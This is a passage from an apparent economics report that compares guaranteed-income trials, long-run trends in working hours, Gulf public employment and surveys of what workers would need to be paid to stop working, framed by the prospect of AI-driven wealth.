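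Three American trials paid less. Baby's First Years gave $333 a month to 400 mothers who were below the poverty line when their children were born, and $20 a month to another 600. *Unconditional Cash Transfers and Maternal Employment* (Sauval, Duncan and colleagues, 2024) found no detectable difference in the mothers' employment or their households' earnings over four years, though the larger payment seems to have reduced the mothers' working hours at the height of the pandemic. Chelsea Eats, in Massachusetts, paid $400 a month for nine months and had no significant effect on employment or hours. The Compton Pledge, in California, moderately reduced recipients' other income.

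Finland ran a two-year experiment in which 2,000 unemployed people received €560 a month in place of their usual benefit. Bernhard and colleagues cite an evaluation that found no effect on employment. In Kenya, a charity has been giving adults in some poor villages about 75 cents a day, for up to 12 years. Early results from 2023 showed no overall fall in work, but people moved from wage jobs into self-employment.

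The comparison also includes two older American programs. Between 1968 and 1980, the federal government ran four experiments with a negative income tax, a payment that shrinks as a family's earnings rise. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982.

| Program | Payment | Duration | Recipients | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenResearch, Texas and Illinois | $1,000 a month | 3 years | 1,000 low-income adults aged 21–40 | Employment −4.1 points; −1.3 hours a week |
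| Compton Pledge | about $450 a month | 2 years | 695 people | Moderate fall in other income |
| Baby's First Years | $333 a month | 76 months | 400 poor mothers of newborns | No detectable effect on employment in first four years |
| Chelsea Eats | $400 a month | 9 months | 1,067 residents | No significant effect |
| German pilot | €1,200 a month | 3 years | 107 adults aged 21–40 living alone | Employment −0.3 points; −1.3 hours a week; neither significant |
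| Finland | €560 a month | 2 years | 2,000 unemployed people | No effect on employment |
| Kenya | about 75 cents a day | up to 12 years | Adults in poor villages | No overall fall; more self-employment |
| Negative income tax | Varied; shrank as earnings rose | mostly 3–5 years | Low-income families | Hours fell, by disputed amounts |
| Alaska dividend | $1,606 in 2019 | Permanent | All residents | No change in employment; part-time work +1.8 points |

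### Why the results differ

Many of these trials were too small to detect an effect the size of the one OpenResearch found. Half of the 30 randomized pilots that Corinth and Mayhew reviewed had 151 recipients or fewer. In a pilot with 151 recipients and a control group of 175, where about half of the participants work, chance alone can move the estimated effect on employment by up to 11 percentage points in either direction. On average, researchers also lost track of 37 percent of a pilot's participants, which widens the margin to about 14 points. The published effects range from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 20, and much of that spread is probably due to chance.

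Across all 30 pilots, employment rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points. In the four with at least 500 recipients, which include more than half of all recipients, it fell by an average of 3.2 points. The larger trials deserve more weight, but they also have faults. The biggest, in Los Angeles, gave $1,000 a month to 3,202 people for a year and lost track of 55 percent of its sample.

The size of the payment explains much of the rest. If the effect OpenResearch found scales in proportion to the money, the extra $313 a month in Baby's First Years would reduce employment by about 1.4 percentage points. But with 1,000 mothers in the study, the margin of error is about 6 points. The same calculation for Chelsea Eats gives an expected fall of 1.7 points and a margin of about 5. Neither trial could have distinguished an effect this small from no effect. Vivalt and colleagues report that the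 estimates from Baby's First Years imply a fall in earnings per dollar received similar to their own.

The German result is also closer to the American one than it looks. Its margin of error on employment is about 5 percentage points, so a fall of 4 points is still possible. German recipients worked 1.3 hours a week less than the control group, the same gap as in the American trial, though the German trial had so few recipients that its gap could be chance. The trials may differ mainly in how people cut back. In Germany, the share working full-time fell by about 5 points and the share working part-time rose by 3, while in the American trial the reduction came mostly from people going without a job. The Germans had steadier jobs to begin with, and at least some of them could reduce their hours without quitting.

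One German finding is harder to reconcile with the theory that a guaranteed income raises the reservation wage. When the researchers asked what monthly pay people would need to accept a new job, recipients named about €2,420 after tax and the control group about €2,500. The difference is within the margin of error and gives no support to the idea that the payments made recipients choosier about pay.

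How people respond to cash also depends on how poor they are. In the OpenResearch trial, participants who started above the poverty line reduced their income more than those below it, and Corinth and Mayhew find a similar, modest pattern across pilots. A mother living on very little may need both the payment and the wage. In a poor village, cash can also buy tools or stock for a shop, which makes an hour of work more productive and gives people a reason to work more.

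Benefit rules can change what a trial tests. The unemployed Finns already received benefits of about the same size as the basic income, so the experiment did not make them much richer while they were out of work, but it let them keep the money if they found a job. It therefore tested whether a better reward for working would increase employment, and is poor evidence on whether extra wealth reduces it. In the negative income tax experiments, by contrast, families lost part of the payment as they earned more, so both the income effect and the substitution effect pushed them to work less. In an earlier draft, Vivalt and colleagues also list nonrandom selection, errors in the random assignment, uneven dropout and misreported income among the flaws of those experiments. A family that hid its earnings to keep a larger payment would have looked as though it had stopped working.

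Duration is harder to separate from the other differences. Few people would leave a career for nine months of $400 payments. Even in a long program, participants may not know at the start how long the payments will last. *Cash Transfers and Their Effect on Maternal and Young Children's Health* reports that Baby's First Years first promised payments for 40 months and later extended them to 52 and then 76. The mothers therefore could not have planned from the start around six years of income.

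Alaska's dividend is permanent and goes to everyone, but it is worth only about $130 a month. The best-known study of its effects found no change in employment, but another, which Corinth and Mayhew cite, found that a 10 percent rise in income reduced work by up to 1.5 percent among men and 1.8 percent among married women. People also spend the dividend in local shops, which may then hire more workers and hide a fall in the number of people who want to work. Casino payments to members of the Eastern Cherokee are also lasting, and a study of them found no effect on parents' employment.

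Some evidence from outside the trials suggests larger effects. In 2021 the US government paid parents up to $3,600 for each child under six and $3,000 for each older child. Lippold and Łuczywek used tax records to compare families on either side of the age-six cutoff, and estimated that a 10 percent rise in income reduced employment among parents of young children by 3.4 percent. The equivalent figure in the OpenResearch trial is 1.9 percent. The pandemic was still disrupting schools and childcare, so parents may have had unusually strong reasons to stay at home.

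### How people read the same numbers

Landry (2024) observes that both supporters and critics of guaranteed income have been quick to claim the recent results for their side. Some of the disagreement comes from weak comparisons. *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Economic Security Project, reviews more than 40 pilots and concludes that cash strengthens employment. One of its main examples is a pilot in Seattle, where employment among participants rose from 37 to 66 percent. A before-and-after comparison like this can't show what the cash did, because employment might have risen without it. In the OpenResearch trial, employment rose by about 14 points among recipients, but it rose slightly more in the control group.

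The group also argues that when people work less, they usually drop a second or third job to be with their children. It cites single parents in the OpenResearch trial, who were 18 percent less likely to hold two jobs. That may be true of single parents, but across all recipients the fall in work came mostly from main jobs, and the time diaries show no increase in childcare.

In *A guaranteed income won't stop people from wanting to work*, the economists Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo (2025) accept that standard models predict less work, and that people might be tempted to take time off now at the expense of skills they would need later. But they cite evidence from aid programs, including some that give very poor families a cow, a sewing machine or beehives along with training and support, that people in these programs work as much as others or more. This is good evidence that help does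 not make poor people idle, but weaker evidence about a guaranteed income in a rich country. Unlike shares in an AI company, which would pay their owner without any work, a cow or a sewing machine is only useful to someone who works with it, so it raises the return to work as well as the family's wealth.

Banerjee and Duflo's title is also about wanting to work, and people can want to work even when they work moderately less. More than 90% of the OpenResearch recipients who would have worked without the money still worked while receiving it.

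In an essay on the same trial, republished by Asia Times, the economics writer Noah Smith called the early figure of 2 percent leaving work significant because nobody can live on $1,000 a month. He argued that a much larger payment would lead a much larger share of people to stop working, which would raise the program's cost and probably destroy its political support. The revised figure of 4.1 points strengthens his claim that the effect is significant. His prediction about larger payments is plausible but untested, since every recipient in the trial got the same amount. Corinth and Mayhew found no sign that pilots with larger payments, relative to participants' income, had larger effects on employment, but their estimates are so noisy that they could easily have missed a real pattern. The lottery studies do suggest that larger sums lead more people to quit, but with a smaller effect per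 dollar.

Many of Smith's readers replied that more leisure is the point of a basic income. Smith accepts that free time is valuable but says it must be weighed against the lost production, the cost of the payments and the damage done by the taxes that fund them. He adds that childcare and housework are as valuable as paid work, but says recipients did not spend more time on them.

Smith probably lists too many costs. The payment moves money from taxpayers to recipients, so it is not a loss to the country as a whole. When production falls because someone gives up $100 of pay for a free day, that person presumably values the day at $100 or more, and everyone else mainly loses the tax on that $100. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner use this reasoning in *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), a brief from Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, to judge basic income by its effect on public revenue.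 In the German trial, which Kasy worked on, the shift towards part-time work cost the state about €90 a month per recipient, or 7.5 percent of the payment, though the true figure could be zero. Vivalt and colleagues put the loss at about 4 cents per dollar in the United States, where the recipients paid little tax.

By this measure, working less was a small part of the cost of both programs. But the reasoning applies best to small payments. A generous income for everyone would need far more revenue. If governments raised it by taxing wages, they would lose more revenue for each person who stopped working, and the higher taxes would discourage others from working. The cost would be lower if the money came from AI profits or if machines could do the work that people gave up. Smith's objection that the economy would collapse without janitors, farm workers and cooks weakens as automation spreads.

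### From three years of payments to a permanent income

AEI's *New Study Exposes the Problem with Unconditional Aid* argues that short-term payments probably understate the effect of a permanent national program. A Cato Institute commentary, also critical of basic income, acknowledges the objection that a temporary payment to young volunteers is no test of a universal one, but replies that such a trial could understate the effect as well as overstate it. The critics have good reasons to expect a larger response from a permanent income, though the size of that response is uncertain.

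One reason is the total amount, since the OpenResearch recipients got about $34,000 more than the control group over three years, whereas $1,000 a month for life is worth almost $300,000 to someone aged 44. According to the standard theory of saving, people who know that a payment will end should spread it over the rest of their lives. Vivalt and colleagues calculate that recipients would then have saved about 90 percent of the money and spent only about $95 a month more. But they seem to have used nearly all of it as it came, either to buy goods or to work less. The short duration may therefore have reduced their response by less than the theory implies. Still, American lottery winners, whose money can last a lifetime, give up 52 cents of pay per dollar of yearly income, compared with 28 cents in this trial.

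Leaving a job is also riskier when the income has an end date. A 30-year-old who quits for three years has to find work again at 33, with a gap to explain and out-of-date skills. The recipients tried to find jobs in the final year, which suggests that they were thinking about this. Someone with a permanent income could leave without planning to return. But a temporary payment may also encourage people to take a break while it lasts, which may explain some of the time off in the trial.

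The payment was also too small to live on. It came to $12,000 a year, well below the 2019 poverty line of about $21,000 for a family of three, the average household size in the trial. People who can only choose between a full-time job and no job will quit once the payment reaches a certain threshold, which was nearly nine-tenths of their pay in the earlier example. A payment worth a third of their pay would not change their behavior, but one worth their full pay would lead them to stop working. Real people have different thresholds, so employment would fall more gradually, but we can't tell from the response to $1,000 a month how many people would leave at $3,000. Multiplying the effect by three gives a fall of about 12 points. The true figure could be much larger if many people's thresholds are between $1,000 and $3,000, or smaller if those who liked their jobs least had already left at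 $1,000.

Like a lottery win, a trial leaves the rest of the economy unchanged. The German pilot paid about a hundred people in a country of more than 80 million, so it could not have changed wages or norms about work the way a universal income might.

The OpenResearch payments arrived while wages for low-paid Americans were rising quickly. The $12,000 a year was a little over a third of the control group's average earnings. If AI halved those earnings, the same payment would be about three-quarters of them, and many more people might decide that a job was no longer worth having.

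## Have whole societies worked less as they grew richer?

Lottery studies and cash trials examine a few people who receive money while the society around them stays the same. The history of working hours shows what happens when a whole country grows richer over generations and its wages, laws and habits change too. In the essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in the leading countries would rise four- to eightfold within a hundred years. He expected people to share the remaining work in "three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week", which he thought would be enough to satisfy most people's need to work.

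With four years to go, Keynes's forecast of income has proved much more accurate than his forecast of hours. *How much will you work in the future?* (Krusell, 2016) reports that labor productivity has risen almost fourfold since the Second World War alone. But the average American working week has fallen only from about 47 hours in Keynes's day to 34.2 in 2024, according to Econlib. Krusell finds that hours in a set of rich countries have fallen by an average of 0.45 percent a year since the war. At that rate, Americans would reach a 15-hour week in about 180 years.

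Keynes assumed a much stronger taste for free time than people have shown. If income rises eightfold while the week shrinks from 47 hours to 15, output per hour must rise about 25-fold, which means hours fall by roughly 0.35 percent for each 1 percent rise in productivity. *Global Labour Hours in Paid and Unpaid Work* (Andreescu, Loubes and colleagues, 2025) estimates that hours have actually fallen since 1800 by about 0.15 percent for each 1 percent rise. Keynes saw a possible reason people might keep working, since he distinguished needs that people feel whatever their neighbors have from the wish to be better off than their neighbors, and accepted that this wish might be insatiable.

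### Hours per worker and hours per person

Working hours have fallen a long way. In 1870, workers in most of the early industrial countries put in more than 3,000 hours a year, according to Our World in Data's *Are we working more than ever?* (2020), which draws on work by the economic historians Michael Huberman and Chris Minns. Since then, annual hours have fallen by nearly 60 percent in Germany and around 40 percent in Britain. In the United States, they have also fallen by around 40 percent, from nearly 3,000 to about 1,800. The working day shortened first, from ten hours in the 1880s to eight by 1920. Saturday became a day off by about 1940, and most of the later reductions came from holidays, sick leave and earlier retirement.

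These figures somewhat overstate the change. The numbers up to 1938 cover full-time production workers outside farming, while those from 1950 cover everyone with a job, including part-timers (Our World in Data, *Annual working hours per worker*, 2025). In 1900, farm and government employees made up 40 percent of American workers and had shorter average weeks than the rest. *A Century of Work and Leisure* (Ramey and Francis, 2009) puts the average week for all workers that year at 53 hours, whereas an older series without those two groups gives 58.5. If the gap was similar in 1870, the American decline is closer to a third than to 40 percent.

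A larger problem is that hours per worker leave out people without jobs. Ramey and Francis found that the American working week fell by almost 16 hours between 1900 and 2005, but hours per person of working age fell by only five or six. The share of people aged 14 and over in work rose from 55 to 64 percent over the same period, mainly because women took paid jobs. People aged 25 to 54 worked as many hours on average in 2005 as in 1900, because the rise in women's hours offset the fall in men's.

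All the decline in work per person came from the young and the old. Teenagers and people in their early twenties worked less but spent nearly all the freed time in school. People over 65 gained 14 hours of leisure a week. Those aged 25 to 54 gained five hours between 1900 and 1980 but had lost them by 2005. Total leisure over a lifetime rose by almost 50 percent, almost entirely because people lived longer.

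Chandar notes that for decades about 90 percent of American households with children have had at least one working adult. Greater wealth has so far led very few families to live without a wage. Families have instead used it to work shorter weeks, start work later in life and spend longer in retirement.

### Did income or the law shorten the week?

Standard macroeconomic models assume that hours worked stay constant in the long run, because the income and substitution effects of a higher wage cancel out. American data since 1950 fit this well. Boppart and Krusell (2016), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, argue that those data are the exception. In the longer record and in most other countries, hours fall by a little under half a percent a year, which halves them over 150 years. Boppart and Krusell show that stable preferences can produce this pattern if the income effect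 stays slightly stronger than the substitution effect, however rich the society becomes.

A simple example shows how such preferences work. A person with no unearned income consumes c = wh, where w is the wage and h is hours, and chooses h to maximize

c^(1−σ)/(1−σ) − b·h²/2

As before, σ sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The person stops adding hours when the value of the extra pay, w·(wh)^(−σ), equals the burden of the extra work, b·h. Solving for hours gives

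h = (w^(1−σ)/b)^(1/(1+σ))

A 1 percent rise in the wage therefore reduces hours by about (σ−1)/(σ+1) percent. At σ = 1, the two effects cancel and hours never change. At σ = 1.35, hours fall by 0.15 percent for each 1 percent rise in the wage, in line with the global estimate from Andreescu and colleagues. Doubling the wage would cut hours by 10 percent and raise income by 80 percent. A 24-fold rise, roughly the growth in world productivity between 1800 and 2025, would cut hours by 38 percent. Actual hours per person of working age also fell by 38 percent, from 2,100 a year to 1,300.

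Krusell attributes the flat American figures since 1950 to several temporary forces. Hours kept falling until about 1980, when the Reagan administration cut taxes and transfers. Women were entering the workforce, the baby boomers were reaching their prime working years, and most workers' wages stagnated, so they had little extra income that would let them work less. In France and Germany, hours have fallen by about 1 percent a year. If productivity keeps growing at its past rate, Krusell expects the 40-hour week to shrink to 33 hours in 50 years.

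Comparisons between countries give some support to this account. For *How Do Hours Worked Vary with Income?*, Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and Lagakos (2016) assembled household surveys from 80 countries and focused on 48 that measured hours in the same way throughout the year. Adults in the poorest third of countries worked 28.5 hours a week on average, counting people without jobs as zero, compared with 18.9 in the richest third. Lower employment accounted for about three-quarters of the gap. Individuals with higher wages also tended to work fewer hours, and once Bick and colleagues controlled for wages, a country's wealth made no significant difference. This suggests that people in poor countries work long hours mainly because each hour pays so little. Their later paper, *Why are Average Hours Worked Lower in Richer Countries?*, models both income effects and taxes, and attributes most of the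 decline in hours to income effects.

Gethin and Saez (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *How Much Does the World Work?* Using surveys from 160 countries, they find that hours worked per adult are only weakly related to national income. The weekly average is 23 hours in low-income countries, 26 in upper-middle-income countries and 20 in high-income ones, according to NBER's summary of their data, *Variation in Working Hours Across Countries and Over Time* (2025). Among people aged 20 to 59, total hours hardly change as countries develop, because women's paid work rises as men's falls. The young and the old do work less in rich countries, but Gethin and Saez attribute this to schools and pensions. Once they account for both, income no longer predicts how much these groups work.

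The two teams' figures for rich countries are close, at 18.9 and 20 hours. They differ more for poor countries, at 28.5 and 23 hours, where surveys have to capture seasonal farm work and unpaid family labor. This difference matters a lot for economic history but less for a forecast about countries that are already rich, since both datasets show people in rich countries working less than those in middle-income ones.

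The disagreement over causes matters more. Gethin and Saez argue that governments, rather than individuals, decide how much people work. High-tax countries have shorter hours, but the link disappears once they account for working-time rules and the share of workers with formal contracts. People in countries with the strictest rules, such as France, work about 20 percent fewer hours than people in countries with none. American history also suggests that the law matters. Wake Forest University's *3 ways AI can smooth our inevitable move to a four-day workweek* (2024) traces the 40-hour week to the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 and notes that little has changed since, though the country has become several times richer. Andreescu and colleagues find that most of the worldwide reduction in hours came between 1860 and 1980, during the rise of trade unions and workers' parties, which is why they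 call their estimate a "political" elasticity.

But these findings do not rule out the income effect. A country needs money to keep teenagers in school and pay pensions, so a study that holds schooling and pensions constant removes two of the main ways in which wealth could reduce work. A pension is also unearned income, so people who stop working when a government starts to pay them one are responding much as lottery winners do. Voters may also support limits on the working week because they can now afford to work less. It is reasonable to think that wealth made shorter hours affordable, while unions and legislators determined when they came and who got them. If so, a sudden AI boom would not shorten the working week by itself, and two equally rich countries could respond very differently.

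### Mass unemployment or a three-day week

In *AI, Unemployment and Work* (2026), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Alex Tabarrok points out that a 40 percent unemployment rate and a three-day week involve, "to a first approximation", the same amount of work. If 60 percent of people work five days a week, they supply as many hours as everyone working three. Most people would regard the unemployment as a catastrophe and the short week as a triumph, and Tabarrok argues that the difference is in how a society distributes the work. Hours in the United States have already fallen by this much since 1870 without a lasting rise in unemployment. He estimates that work took up about 30 percent of a person's whole life in 1870 and takes up about 10 percent now.

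The comparison leaves out pay. Suppose ten people each work five days a week at $100 a day, and AI reduces the work that employers need from 50 days a week to 30. If six people keep full-time jobs, they still earn $500 a week each and the other four earn nothing. If all ten work three days at the same daily rate, each earns $300. The three-day week is a clear improvement only if daily pay rises by two-thirds, to about $167, or if the workers receive the missing $200 from somewhere else. Over the past 150 years, daily pay rose by much more than was needed to make up for shorter weeks, because productivity gains went largely into wages. If the gains from AI go to the owners of machines instead, shorter weeks would make most workers poorer unless the government redistributed some of the profits. Tabarrok proposes an "AI dividend" along with more public holidays.

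Whether a society can share out the remaining hours also depends on which tasks AI takes over. If it does two-fifths of every job, employers can shorten everyone's week. But if it does all of a translator's job and none of a nurse's, the translator would need years of training to take over two days of the nurse's week. Tabarrok thinks AI is general enough to make many kinds of workers more productive, including those with few skills, but accepts that it might leave some people unemployable. Fixed costs also give companies a reason to hire fewer people for longer hours, because they have to recruit, train and, in the United States, often insure each employee however many days that person works.

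Employers are not yet using the time AI saves to shorten working hours. In Lichtenberg (2026), *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says*, the technology chief of the data company Dun & Bradstreet describes cutting an eight-hour task to two hours and then asking for more work to fill the day. This is a fair objection to the view that shorter weeks will come quickly or that employers will offer them voluntarily. It is a weaker objection to a prediction about decades, since nineteenth-century factory owners did not volunteer shorter days either. Workers got them by bargaining, by voting, and by choosing employers who offered better hours as pay rose.

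American history includes examples of both outcomes. Gethin and Saez note that hours among people of prime working age fell sharply only once, during the Great Depression, when millions lost their jobs. A third possibility is that 40 percent of people stop working because they no longer need the money. Total hours would again be the same, but the cause would be voluntary withdrawal instead of displacement.

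### Wages, rents and the working rich

The long-run record mostly shows how people respond to higher wages. Higher wages let people afford more time off (the income effect), but they also increase the pay lost by taking it (the substitution effect), and the second effect offsets most of the first. At the historical elasticity of −0.15, productivity would have to rise about 240-fold to shorten the American work week from 34 hours to 15. Unearned income has an income effect but no substitution effect, so a society that received its AI wealth as dividends or state payments could reduce its working hours much faster than the past two centuries suggest.

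Chandar's contrast between idle aristocrats and today's hard-working high earners depends on this difference. Its effect can be large in the model of hours from the beginning of this report, h = (1 − b·y/w)/(1 + b). With b = 1.5, a landowner who receives 60 in rent and could earn 100 by working all the time would work only 0.04 of the time. A surgeon who also has 60 in unearned income but could earn 1,000 would work 0.36 of the time, slightly less than the 0.40 for someone with no unearned income. Chandar thinks twentieth-century technology raised educated workers' pay so much that people near the top of the income scale began to behave like the surgeon.

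Survey data fit this story. Bick and colleagues find that better-paid people work fewer hours in most countries, but in the richest countries hours are flat or rise with the wage. In the United States, low-paid workers once had the longest weeks, and now high-paid workers do. This doesn't prove that high pay causes long hours, because people who work 60 hours a week are more likely to get promoted, and in some professions only those who accept long weeks can earn high pay. But it does show that wealth and hard work can go together when the wealth comes from a salary.

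AI could strengthen this pattern or reverse it. If it makes a small group of experts far more productive, they may work even longer hours. If it can do what lawyers and analysts do, their wages will fall while the value of their savings rises, and they will resemble the landowner. Keynes called the idle rich of his day, who had "an independent income but no associations or duties or ties", an "advance guard" for everyone else. He thought most of them had failed to find a good use for their freedom.

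### Citizens of the Gulf states

No country has yet given all its people a large income from machines, but the oil states of the Persian Gulf have shared out much wealth that their citizens did not produce by working, largely through public jobs. In 2001, most Gulf states employed more than 60 percent of their national workforce in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90 percent, according to figures cited by Chan and colleagues. These jobs offered more security, lighter workloads and better pay than private ones. Migrants filled most of the private jobs, so the economy could grow without much labor from citizens, as an automated economy might.

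Unlike a guaranteed income, this arrangement pays citizens only while they hold the post, so it doesn't reward them for leaving work, but it does give them a reason to refuse other work. Chan and colleagues report that youth unemployment in the region has often been voluntary, with young citizens waiting for a state post instead of taking a private job.

Graduates can often earn more by waiting for a state job than by taking a private one. Suppose a state post pays twice as much as a private job, a career lasts 30 years, and taking a private job means giving up one's place in the queue. A graduate who waits four years without pay for the post and then works 26 in it earns as much as 52 years of private work would pay. Even a wait of nearly 15 years would pay off, ignoring interest and the risk of never getting a post. A family with one or two state salaries can usually let the graduate live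 at home in the meantime. During the wait, the graduate would take a private job only at a wage well above what private employers offer migrants who can do the same work.

Official statistics can also mislead, because people in government jobs count as employed even if they have little to do. A government that distributed AI profits through guaranteed jobs could keep its participation rate high while people did less useful work. Such jobs may still be good for people. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that public employees in Arab countries are happier and more satisfied with their lives than private-sector employees, though this may reflect the pay and conditions more than the work itself.

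Gulf governments began trying to change this system before oil prices crashed in 2014, and the crash made the effort more urgent. Since 2011, Saudi Arabia has graded private companies by the share of Saudis they employ and restricted visas for foreign workers at those that fall short. In 2022, the United Arab Emirates began requiring private companies with at least 50 employees to raise the share of citizens in their skilled jobs by two percentage points a year. Chan and colleagues report that citizens' reluctance to accept lower pay and gaps in their skills have slowed the move to private work. Among Saudi women, however, laws and norms had kept more people out of work than the country's wealth had. The share of Saudi women in the labor force rose from under a fifth in 2016 to over a third by 2022, after the government relaxed rules on where women could work and let them drive.

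The Gulf evidence best supports the narrow claim that a comfortable alternative makes people choosier about jobs. It is less useful for predicting how many people would stop working if they received the money without having to hold a job, since few Gulf citizens have had that choice.

### Cheaper leisure

People may also work less because free time has become more enjoyable, even if they are no richer. A phone and an internet connection now provide more entertainment than most people could once have bought. In the simple model, more enjoyable free time raises b, the weight on free time, and leaves the wage and unearned income unchanged.

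Mark Aguiar, Mark Bils, Kerwin Charles and Erik Hurst studied this possibility in *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men*, first circulated in 2017. American men aged 21 to 30 had cut their working hours more than older men since 2000, and time diaries showed that they were spending much more time on video games and other recreational computing. Men without jobs have more time to play, so the extra gaming could be a result of working less. To separate cause from effect, the economists estimated how young men divide each additional hour of free time among activities. They found that gaming is a "leisure luxury", an activity that takes a growing share of free time as total free time rises. But gaming had grown by more than the extra free time could explain, and they attributed the excess to better games and computers. They calculated that these improvements reduced young men's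 working hours by 1.5 to 3 percent, or 38 to 79 percent of the gap that had opened up with older men. In the simple model with b = 1.5 and no unearned income, b would have to rise by only about 2.5 to 5 percent to produce this reduction.

The main objection is that the method attributes everything it cannot explain to better technology. Young men may have started to play more because their friends did, or because gaming had become more respectable for adults, and neither would mean that games had drawn them away from work. Employers may also have wanted fewer young men without degrees, which would have reduced their hours even if games had not improved. The estimated effect is also small, with an upper end of about one hour in a 40-hour week.

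In *Cheap Thrills* (2020), Alexandr Kopytov, Nikolai Roussanov and Mathieu Taschereau-Dumouchel argue more broadly that people work less when recreation becomes cheaper relative to other goods. People need free time to use things like televisions, so cheaper recreation makes an hour off worth more. Using data from rich countries, they estimate that falling recreation prices can explain a large fraction of the long decline in hours. On this view, Boppart and Krusell attribute to the income effect some of the decline that cheaper recreation caused.

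Wages rose and recreation became cheaper over the same decades, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Ramey and Francis found that leisure among Americans aged 25 to 54 fell between 1980 and 2005, while video recorders, home computers and games consoles were spreading. This fits poorly with a simple version of the theory, though other changes, such as women's entry into paid work, may have hidden the effect of cheaper recreation.

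The two explanations lead to different predictions about who would withdraw from work because of AI. The income effect depends on people having more money, so it should appear first among those who own shares or receive state payments. Better entertainment reaches almost everyone at once, including people with poor job prospects and little income of their own, though they could stop working only if someone else supported them.

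## How much would people need to be paid to stop working, and how do they fare if they do?

Few lottery winners or trial participants receive enough to live on, so researchers can learn little from their behavior about what it would take for most people to stop working. Another method is to ask workers directly, as the polling organization More in Common did in June and July 2026 for *What is Work For?*, a study by Julian Jacobs of Oxford University and Google DeepMind. The survey covered 8,234 adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, of whom 7,106 had jobs. The Indian respondents came from an online sample and 77 percent were graduates, so they do not represent Indian workers as a whole.

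Each worker first considered quitting in return for a guaranteed income of 60 percent of their current salary, with health cover, pension and paid leave unchanged. The offer then rose in steps of 10 percentage points to 120 percent. The lowest offer a worker accepts is their reservation income. Slightly more than half would leave for 80 percent of their pay, about 65 percent would leave for 90 percent, and about 75 percent would leave for full pay. Offers above full pay persuaded few others, and 20 percent refused even the highest offer. The share refusing it was 16 percent in Britain, 18 percent in Denmark and the United States, and 29 percent in India, and hardly varied with income.

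Jacobs describes the choice with a simple equation. A worker is indifferent between staying and leaving when the payment T equals

T = M + (N₁ − N₀)/α

Here M is the worker's pay, N₁ is everything else they get from the job, N₀ is what they would get from life without it, and α converts money into the same units. If a job offers purpose or company that the worker could not find elsewhere, T is larger than M. But the median worker, counting those who refused every offer, would leave for 80 percent of their pay. On a salary of $60,000, that person would give up $12,000 a year to leave the job. Jacobs also finds that 81 percent of respondents are satisfied with their jobs. The two findings are compatible because people can like their work and still like free time more.

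The lowest offer was 60 percent, so some people who accepted it might have accepted less. Others may have turned down early offers because they guessed that better ones would follow.

### What people value in a job, and what they would do without it

Jacobs also asked workers to rate the importance of different aspects of a job, and sorted the workers into four groups by what they rated highest. Transactional workers put pay and benefits first. Intrinsic workers care most about purpose, learning and contributing to society, community workers about belonging and meeting people, and status-driven workers about recognition. Jacobs separately asked how they would spend their time if they lost their job and received a basic income, and let them choose several answers.

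| Group | Share of classified workers | Median reservation income | Median without those who refused every offer | Refused 120% | Would volunteer or care for others | Would do paid work or start a business |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 26% | 80% | 70% | 14% | 46% | 39% |
| Intrinsic | 33% | 90% | 80% | 23% | 57% | 46% |
| Community | 23% | 80% | 70% | 17% | 51% | 46% |
| Status-driven | 17% | 70% | 60% | 17% | 45% | 55% |

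Among transactional workers, 79 percent would spend time on rest, hobbies or travel, and only 11 percent would look for another full-time job.

The medians exaggerate the differences between the groups because the offers rose in steps of 10 points. After adjusting for income, occupation, age and other traits, Jacobs finds that intrinsic workers ask for about 2 points more than transactional ones. The gap grows to 5 or 6 points when the calculation includes people who refused every offer. On a $60,000 salary, these estimates range from about $1,100 to $3,500 a year. The groups also overlap. Almost a third of the classified workers gave their top rating to two or three kinds of reward, and Jacobs assigned them to the group for which such a high rating was rarest. Many people outside the transactional group therefore care about pay as much as any other reward.

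Status-driven workers ask for the least money to quit, although one might expect them to hold on to their jobs. Jacobs suggests that they would use the money to look for a more prestigious job or start a company. They are also the most confident of finding another job, and confident workers tend to ask for less. Many people who say they would quit their job do not intend to stop working, which matters for any forecast of withdrawal.

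### Paying people to leave

Some governments already make offers of this kind. In 2022, the Netherlands set up a €24.3 billion fund to cut nitrogen pollution, partly by paying dairy farmers to give up their farms. Nationwide protests followed, and one protester, a vet whose living depended on dairy farms, said, "I don't want a bag of money from the government." In an earlier poll, 40 percent of Dutch farmers had said they were willing to give up their business for the right price.

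In *On Paying Workers to Stop Working* (2025), Pelc tests attitudes to "wage buyouts", which, unlike a basic income, pay people only if they stop working. The paper reports three experiments with more than 7,500 Americans. In the first, employed people rated how willing they would be to leave their job "for the foreseeable future" in return for a monthly check equal to their full salary. When the question did not mention who would pay, 69 percent leaned towards accepting and a quarter towards refusing. About 32 percent were fully willing and 8 percent were not willing at all.

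Manufacturing workers were somewhat more willing than others, and miners had the highest average of any industry. Men and women gave similar answers, as did people with different levels of education. Pelc takes this as evidence against the common view that blue-collar men are unusually attached to hard work for its own sake.

Pelc randomly assigned respondents to read that the check would come from the government, from their former employer, or from no named source. Average willingness was 6.39 out of 10 for a government check, about 6.8 for an unnamed source, and 7.07 for an employer's check. Pelc had expected this order. People who take pride in supporting themselves may feel that a state payment makes them dependent, while a check from their former employer preserves a tie to the workplace and may soften the loss of identity. Respondents may also have seen an employer's check as something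 they had earned, like a pension. The experiment shows that the payer matters but does not test these explanations. The evidence that people dislike a government check is fairly strong, but the preference for an employer's check over one from an unnamed source could be due to chance.

If these preferences hold outside surveys, companies that replace staff with AI would find it easier to persuade people to leave than a government would. But payments from employers would not reach people who have never had a job.

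In the second experiment, some respondents considered a government program that would require them to stop working, and others considered one that would require them to halve their hours. Both programs would maintain their full salary and health insurance. Average willingness was 6.86 for stopping and 8.17 for half-time work, which suggests that people don't see work only as a burden. Many seem to want to work much less without stopping entirely, an arrangement few employers now offer at full pay.

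### Workers who expect AI to replace them ask for less

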